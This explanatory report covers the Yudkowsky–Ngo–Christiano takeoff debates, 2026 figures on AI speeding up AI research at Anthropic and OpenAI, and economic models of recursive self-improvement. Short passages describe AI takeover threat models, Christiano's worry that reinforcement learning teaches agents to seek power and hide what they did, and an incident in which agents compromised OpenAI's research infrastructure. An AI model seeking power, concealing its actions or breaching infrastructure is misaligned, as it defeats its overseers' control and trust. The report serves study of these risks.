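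If that counts, Yudkowsky answered, then expected utility should get credit for every algorithm that uses it, such as the optimal stopping rules that tell a house-hunter when to stop looking. He thought such credit would be too easy to get, invalid and beside the point, since the question was whether these structures would appear inside an advanced AI. He was right, but his own theory, like the central limit theorem, applies only where its assumptions hold. The theorem works for coin tosses because they are independent, but one recession can cause many mortgage defaults at once, so a bank that relied on the bell curve could badly underestimate its losses. Likewise, expected utility predicts what an agent will do only if the agent weighs outcomes in that way, and Ngo doubted that future AI would.

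Yudkowsky also argued that there was little left to predict. He said we have only "two major datapoints" for general optimisers, natural selection and humans, and we have already seen what both of them did. In his view, people who refuse to reason from these will rely on some other theory without admitting it. But Ngo thought that, with so few cases available, it was a serious omission that nobody had used the theory to discover anything new about either.

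Yudkowsky did make one advance prediction. He said that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to attach weights to features of outcomes and to possible futures, then roughly multiply those weights to divide limited resources between competing plans. Common sense about people does not imply this, and researchers can now test it on many language models.

Yudkowsky did not claim that any of this was as certain as physics. He said that a person lost in a forest has to work out which way is north without a tested theory of forests, and should walk with less confidence than someone with a map. Ngo replied that he thought humanity was less lost than Yudkowsky did, so weaknesses in the theory that implies humanity is lost were highly relevant. Soares thought the two were repeating themselves. He suspected that they disagreed about which kinds of conclusions people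 may draw from which kinds of observations, and that this might explain why Yudkowsky was so much more certain.

### Mediocre self-improvers before great ones

Ngo had opened the discussion with an argument from Paul Christiano, who had taken over the case for gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Output must grow by about 19 per cent a year to double in four years. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

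Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the economy. If it were worth paying a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth paying half as much for one that earned enormous profits. He likewise argued that an AI that improves itself moderately well will come before one that does so very well.

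The jump from chimpanzees to humans looks like a counterexample. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make their systems as useful as possible at every stage.

Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond to the essay, and the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano begins with Yudkowsky's comments. He did not dispute that a slightly worse AI would come first, but he denied that it would come years earlier or have nearly as much effect. Mediocre self-improvement might precede the great kind by a month or an hour. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the machinery of the human brain but nothing like 10 per cent of our effect on the world. Similarly, no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also returned to his comparison with nuclear reactors,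 which behave completely differently once k passes 1.

The reactor comparison also partly supports Christiano. If each improvement triggers k further improvements on average, and k is below 1, then one improvement made by people leads to 1/(1 − k) improvements in total. That is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k rises gradually, human research will therefore become much more productive before the process can run without it. The amount of warning depends on how fast k rises. Long chains of improvements take time, so if k went from 0.9 to 1 within a week, almost nobody would notice in time.

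Christiano's claim about the order of events is very hard to dispute, but Yudkowsky was right that the order does not determine how much time passes between them. Christiano was uncertain about this too, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

In the dialogue with Ngo, Soares suggested that much of the disagreement was about whether there would be a "half-capable" window between systems like GPT-3, which Yudkowsky regarded as shallow memorisers of patterns, and "laserlike" consequentialists, which would pursue an outcome with dangerous force. Much of Ngo's hope depended on a long window, in which people could practise aligning AI with their intentions and might even use the systems of that period to make the world safe. Soares thought Yudkowsky was confident that humanity would not pass slowly through such a window.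 Yudkowsky did not go that far. He mostly did not expect it, but he said that it was "allowed" and that he would have no right to protest if it happened.

After the debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky exchanged comments on a document in which Ngo set out his view. He thought there was a continuum from memorising patterns to general intelligence, because a system that memorises enough patterns from the real world has to start modelling the world. He attributed much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture, which AI systems learn from the start of their training, so he did not expect them to make a similar leap later. He predicted that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research while it was still far from fully general.

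### The 2021 forecasts in late 2026

In the third discussion, Ngo pressed Yudkowsky, who expected advanced AI to kill everyone, for predictions about what would happen before then. Yudkowsky gave several.

The boldest prediction was that this would happen before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. Yudkowsky softened it in November 2021, writing that "expect" had been incautious and that he should have said he would not be the least bit surprised, or that he would very tentatively guess so. The original forecast was wrong. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune article of November 2026, reported that Waymo's driverless service was giving more than half a million rides a week. The softened version is too weak to score. Yudkowsky had doubted only that regulators would approve the cars in time, not that AI could drive. Regulators did not keep the cars off the market,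 though they can still restrict them, as California did in November 2026 when it decided to bar Waymo from the state's freeways.

When Ngo asked what Yudkowsky did expect to see on sale, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by "online anime companions" with impressively humanlike conversation. Companies could release these without a regulator's permission. Ngo had expected him to name something more advanced. Yudkowsky's forecast was right, though it committed him to little. In November 2026, 404 Media reported on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that a third had used AI as a companion.

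Yudkowsky also expected GDP to stay on its previous trend until the end, because he thought laws and bureaucracy hold the economy back far more than technology does. An AI that could build houses cheaply would, he thought, run into the same rules that stop people from doing so. Ngo agreed that regulation was a huge problem but didn't think it was severe enough to keep AI from changing the economy before a sudden takeoff. So far GDP has stayed close to its previous trend. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, and called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The GDP figures cannot confirm Yudkowsky's explanation, because slow adoption by firms or unreliable AI would produce the same result.

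Yudkowsky was also pessimistic about governments. He thought any given government would, more likely than not, prepare no better for advanced AI than it had for pandemics before 2020. He said two governments might hold a discussion between cabinet officials. In September 2026, according to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. This goes further than he imagined but falls short of a coordinated response.

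The most important forecast concerned the half-capable window. In a comment added in November 2021, Yudkowsky said he would be "very pleasantly surprised" by five years with systems that could dramatically increase world GDP and that people were using for that purpose. Although five years have passed since the conversation, the world has not had five years with such systems in use, because the most capable systems are recent and output has not surged.

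Soares's broader version looks worse for Yudkowsky's side. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Josh Scott, 2026) reports Christiano's view that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade. Systems like these have gone well beyond shallow memorisation, and they have not ended the world. This favours Ngo only modestly, because both men expected the world to survive until AI crossed some dangerous threshold. They disagreed about how much useful time there would be before then.

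Progress in mathematics is limited evidence for Ngo's view over Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky had allowed for it. In the first conversation, he said that his model ruled out "very very little". He thought an AI might prove one theorem just beyond human reach by memorising a vast number of shallow patterns and searching deeply. Commenting on Ngo's document, he added that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026, with the use of AI. Ngo deserves more of the credit because he made the bolder prediction about mathematics, but the result does not contradict Yudkowsky.

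Yudkowsky also suspected that adding more layers to networks like GPT-3 would not by itself produce a "GPT-6" with true general intelligence. OpenAI has since released models called GPT-6, but they do not show whether he was right, because developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning in addition to what they did for GPT-3.

He did name one feat that he thought people could not get from an AI without the world ending. The AI would have to design a tiny machine or organism that could make two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not necessarily their molecules, and put them on a plate. This would require inventing a whole field of engineering in a domain where detailed simulations take too much compute to run many of them. He expected the first AI able to do it to be of the laserlike, world-ending kind. Nobody has tried this, so the clearest example of something his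 model rules out remains untested.

### Where the participants stand now

Yudkowsky has not become more optimistic. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI whose title the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called self-explanatory.

Ngo found the arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected. Yet he left the debate with a higher estimate of the risk from AI, because the measures that might contain it would require more effort and competence from governments than he thought likely. He has since worked on a theory of agents as coalitions of parts with different goals. In *Coalitional agency*, he recalls his earlier argument that more intelligent AI systems will organise their goals more and more systematically, until they end up maximising a single thing of no value to people. He then says that humans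 might prevent this, or the AI systems themselves might, since an agent usually has reason to protect its existing goals. This standard argument about instrumental goals usually supports the case for danger, but Ngo uses it to question whether advanced AI will come to resemble a perfect maximiser.

Christiano's position has changed the most. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. The resulting feedback loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages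 of computing power. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He put the overall risk at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

By November Christiano sounded more alarmed. He said in a Toronto lecture that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the American military. He called the chance "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Days later he said on a podcast that the risk over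 the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one reason he gave for his change of view was the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month.

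Christiano reaches this conclusion without assuming that advanced AI will be a perfect expected-utility maximiser. He worries that reinforcement learning, which developers use to make agents earn as much reward as they can, may teach them to seek power and hide what they have done. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the same concern from his Toronto lecture, that training rewards AI systems for high scores and does not teach them to be genuinely helpful. People can therefore doubt that real systems match the idealised agent, as Ngo does, or expect mediocre self-improvers before great ones, as Christiano does, and still think the danger is close.

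Christiano has also come to take a rapid form of RSI seriously, while agreeing that the real world is messy. Josh Scott reports that Christiano told his audience machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and more often limited by computing power. He still thinks machine learning could see similar gains, because companies are putting much more money and attention into it. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and world output then doubles within a year, his 2018 forecast will have failed, because nothing like a four-year doubling has begun.

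## AI doing AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Christiano's forecast depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, and a few companies hold most of the evidence about that. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this speedup. Both companies use their own models to build the next ones and say that people still direct the work.

### Who does what

Building a large language model takes engineering, such as writing code and keeping thousands of chips running, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude now does much of the engineering. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the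 debugging flag that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

Agents also run experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

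People still make most decisions about what to work on. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research activity, only a minimal fraction was high-level planning. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

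*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Claude was "leading" 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development. Anthropic uses "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision, so a person still decides whether the task is worth doing.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

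As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

Shares like these are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also put the AI share of coding at 80 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* notes that this could mean AI writes 80 per cent of the lines or plays some part in 80 per cent of the work. The second measure would count the whole of a task in which a programmer accepted one AI suggestion and typed the rest.

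Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because the figure measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Since nobody would have been assigned to it, the fixes were useful but did not save Anthropic four years of labour.

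Anthropic also repeats one test with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and that it does not represent a speed-up of real training. Comparing scores on the same test is more informative. In under a year, Claude went from a little below a skilled person to far above one on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

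Choosing the next step in an investigation is closer to the judgement that people still supply. Anthropic picked out 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

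Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better, so a model did not need exceptional judgement to win. A footnote reports that at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions came out better only about 20 per cent of the time. At those two rates, a model would beat the researcher on most decisions only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours.

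### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI mostly measures how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. In May, agents still ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

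These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends them finding something. The number of experiments per active researcher measures research more directly. In August it was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown substantially, so agents don't account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these figures.

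OpenAI claims to have met its 2025 goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### How much faster the research goes

The work that isn't sped up limits how much faster coding can speed up a project, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already encountered this limit, because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

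In July, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much eight times as much code might increase research output. It assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output depends on code and other work according to the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard one in economics. In this formula, multiplying the code by M multiplies research output by M to the power of coding's share of the time. Eight times as much code would therefore multiply a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

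The calculation treats a line of code written in 2026 as worth the same as a line written before 2025. If a 2026 line is worth half as much, M falls from 8 to 4 and the gain falls from 2.83 to 2.

Asking researchers how much AI speeds them up is simpler but less reliable, as METR found in a randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent; METR, 2026). On average, the developers overestimated how much AI had helped them by about 40 percentage points.

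The slowdown finding is now out of date, since coding agents have improved greatly. METR began a second trial in August 2025. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for ten developers from the original group and 4 per cent less for 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the speedup, because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR decided to redesign it.

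METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but the chart may hardly matter to the project. Respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

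Even the lower numbers may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random.

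Anthropic's best-known estimate comes from a similar source, a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams. The median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would with no AI. Anthropic included the estimate in Mythos Preview's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has since said it expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

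In Redwood Research's post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers what a literal 4x gain would mean. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but getting four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, from every technical employee in each hour. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

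### An outside estimate

The best evidence so far comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They studied its internal data and interviewed employees, so the evidence does not depend on self-reports alone. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that they took no payment, though AI companies give METR free use of their models.

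METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

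Readers outside Anthropic cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

METR's estimate and Anthropic's own August risk report can both be right, because they use different baselines. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR compared Anthropic's progress with its own past rate. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

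Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' labour. Models improve through both larger training runs and better algorithms, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so doubling it through labour alone takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times. After allowing for the easiest ideas running out sooner, Cotra arrives at a very uncertain estimate of about 10 times the labour. Anthropic's staff were informally reporting gains of about 12 times from internal models.

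That agreement offers limited reassurance, because people have judged such things badly before and because it depends on AI being the main cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once growth in research compute is counted. His argument uses a model from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone would multiply progress by about 2.1. Quadrupling both labour and compute would multiply it by 4, but only part of that increase could be credited to AI's work.

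People can also doubt self-reports too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt was probably right that 4 times was too high for Mythos Preview, but METR found an acceleration well above his forecast.

### One program or one company

At Anthropic, the self-improvement loop involves the whole company, rather than the single program imagined in 2008. People choose which results to keep, and each new model takes months and a great deal of computing power to train before it helps with the next. This looks more like UberTool, the imaginary company that Hanson doubted could pull ahead by improving its tools in private, than Yudkowsky's seed AI. The firms now improving their own tools have sped up, but they are doing so at the same time as each other.

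People are still part of the loop, so they can interrupt it. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on a model called Astra for security reasons, but its research as a whole continued. The number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, and researchers offset about 85 per cent of that drop by running other models on the idle hardware.

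The company around the model is the sort of messiness Ngo had in mind. Human code review slows the loop down, but if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to buy more chips for them, which speeds the loop up. Tadepalli counts those chips against AI's share of the acceleration. One could also count them as part of the loop, since the company would have had less reason to buy them without the better AI.

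### Self-improvement or ordinary automation

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that some people see AI's growing part in the companies' research as evidence that full automation is coming. They think what is happening now already counts as RSI. The definition doesn't require a system to work without people, and each Claude model has been better than the last at the work that produces the next one. Favaro and Clark add that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, rather than from flashes of genius, and that Claude is now very good at this kind of work. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, people who spend all their time choosing them can direct far more research than before.

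But tools have always helped people build better tools. Engineers have long used computers to design faster computers, and few people call that an intelligence explosion. Automation can also speed up research once without making it keep accelerating. If coding took half of a researcher's time and agents began doing it instantly, the researcher would finish projects twice as fast, but better coding agents would add no further speed. A doubling of yearly progress could therefore be either a one-time gain or the start of continuing acceleration.

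The 2026 figures show that AI helps to build AI and that this help has probably sped up progress noticeably. They don't show that AI can do all the work, or that the acceleration will continue without more labour and chips from outside. The 2008 picture left out the company, so it was wrong about where the feedback loop would run. The idea of feedback still holds, but it now has to include the economics of budgets and staff time.

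Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, expects AI to soon take over the part of AI research that humans still do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.

Many AI researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, and a sceptic can accept all the company data and still doubt Clark's forecast. In both the speed-up test and the supervision project, people set the goal and the scoring method in advance. Choosing the problem and knowing which results to trust may be a different skill. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that more computing power and data might not produce this judgement, in which case further progress would need a new idea. They think this unlikely, because every ability they can measure has so far kept improving. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended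 coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76 per cent, although the judge was another Claude.

The sceptic has a stronger case about research judgement than about coding, where doubters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Clark's forecast could also come true and have little effect, because a model might train a successor without human help but do it more slowly, or less well, than a team of people working with the same model.

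## An economic test of when self-improvement sustains itself

An AI model that trains its own successor might set off an intelligence explosion or change very little, and people who work on RSI disagree about which to expect. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense. Its members' suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that they had different scenarios in mind, including some where the process fizzles out and leaves somewhat better AI and others where AI comes to think in ways that no person can follow.

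In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set that term aside and look for a measurable condition under which AI progress would become a self-sustaining acceleration. This means that progress would speed up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stayed fixed.

### From a growth model to a feedback loop

They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In their version, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700, so A rose 700-fold on that measure. The rate of new progress, written Ȧ, depends on the amount of research labour L and on A itself:

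Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponents are elasticities, meaning that each gives the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. A 1 per cent increase in efficiency therefore changes the rate of new progress by 1−β per cent. Past progress can help researchers by giving them better tools, but it can also hinder them because they have already found the easiest ideas.

Suppose efficiency is growing by 10 per cent a year, and it quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, new progress comes twice as fast, but the base is four times as large, so growth falls to 5 per cent a year. If the elasticity is 1, growth stays at 10 per cent, which is ordinary exponential growth. If it is 1.5, new progress comes eight times as fast and growth rises to 20 per cent. As efficiency continues to improve, the growth rate falls toward zero if the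 elasticity is below 1 and keeps rising if it is above 1.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found elasticities well below 1. Steady progress in those industries has required more and more research.

AI adds another route. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total elasticity E is the sum of the routes:

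E = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A)

Here C is AI capability, and ε(Y, X) is the elasticity of Y with respect to X. Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.4, and 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent. If 1 per cent more capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress fizzles even though AI is helping to improve AI. If it speeds up discovery by 0.9 per cent, the total is 1.12, and progress accelerates.

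### Why full automation does not settle it

Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. In this model, such a machine guarantees only that the route through capability exists. The total can still be below 1 if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough or if the AI researchers run short of something they cannot make themselves.

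Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, show how progress could slow down or speed up. They use r for the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI has taken over all the research, the hardware stays the same, and the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

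Even the fizzle would improve the software about 30-fold in its first year. Eth and Davidson think the leading systems now improve at very roughly this rate, counting the gains from growing hardware. A fizzle would not be very reassuring, because that improvement would start from AI that could already replace the people who built it.

Acceleration also does not require full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research in which some tasks always need a person. In this model, progress can still accelerate without limit if the share of such tasks shrinks fast enough for people to concentrate on the few that remain.

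### The calibration

To put numbers into their condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three quantities that has to exceed 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. One widely used estimate is that efficiency triples every year. The leading companies' staff and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

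Cunningham and colleagues estimate how capability responds to efficiency using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, each doubling of training compute has been associated with about 4.5 more points on the index, which is an elasticity of 6.5 in the formula's units. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

The remaining unknown is how much research effort rises with capability, for which they have almost no direct evidence. They therefore solve for the value needed for self-improvement to sustain itself, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate would about double research effort, enough to produce the next doubling. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would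 meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. Claude had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when there was little sign that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by a little under half, and each round of improvement is weaker than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold.

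This verdict depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates but calculate a threshold from only one, the tripling. The other thresholds in this table are this report's own calculations, which assume that research effort still triples each year and that the 6.5 is unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort needed per index point |
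|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | First stage of training, small models | 42 per cent |
| 2.5 times | First stage of training, largest models | 18 per cent |
| 3 times | First stage of training | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 times | Whole process of making a model | 13 per cent |
| 10 times | Whole process of making a model | 7 per cent |

With a tenfold yearly gain, 9 per cent is enough for the loop to sustain itself. The threshold is a yearly gain of about sevenfold. But if AI has only doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, each point has been worth just 4 per cent, which is too little to sustain the loop in any row of the table.

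The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If the gain was twofold after the first 12 points and fourfold after 16, each of the last four points added about 19 per cent, which is above the 15 per cent threshold, even though the average was still 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues say that the response has probably been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

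They also suggest a way to estimate the response without relying on people's reports of their own productivity, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI models by the value of a smarter model relative to more copies of the old one. Older studies imply that one more index point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies. For the response to reach 0.15, a company would then have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI if the value is 30 per cent, and about all of it if the value is 15 per cent. No company publishes this share. OpenAI has said only that the part of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

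### The case that acceleration is likely

Eth and Davidson are more confident that self-improvement will sustain itself. They cite an estimate for r of 1.4 for image recognition, the best-studied case, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and an estimate of 0.8 for computer chess. For algorithms in general, they compare a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers. This suggests an r of about 4, though they urge particular caution about that figure. They raise their overall estimate because these figures leave out improvements made after training and entirely new abilities. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

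This r measures much the same thing as the return to research that Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1. The two papers' conclusions differ mainly because Eth and Davidson assume that AI has already replaced the researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues consider the partial help that AI gives today. If AI has replaced the researchers, doubling its efficiency doubles the research workforce, and r only has to exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself. With today's partial help, the three quantities that Cunningham and colleagues use multiply to about 0.56. The loop could therefore be too weak now but become strong enough later, even if ideas stay equally hard to find.

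Tadepalli doubts that research can be reduced to a quantity of workers. If it could, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that a given stock of chips can do on those tasks. For self-improvement to sustain itself, progress in both has to outpace the growing difficulty of research. If AI can do only some tasks, the ones left to people limit the pace of research, however efficient the AI becomes. If AI can do nearly every task but efficiency does not improve, the company is spreading a fixed AI workforce over more tasks.

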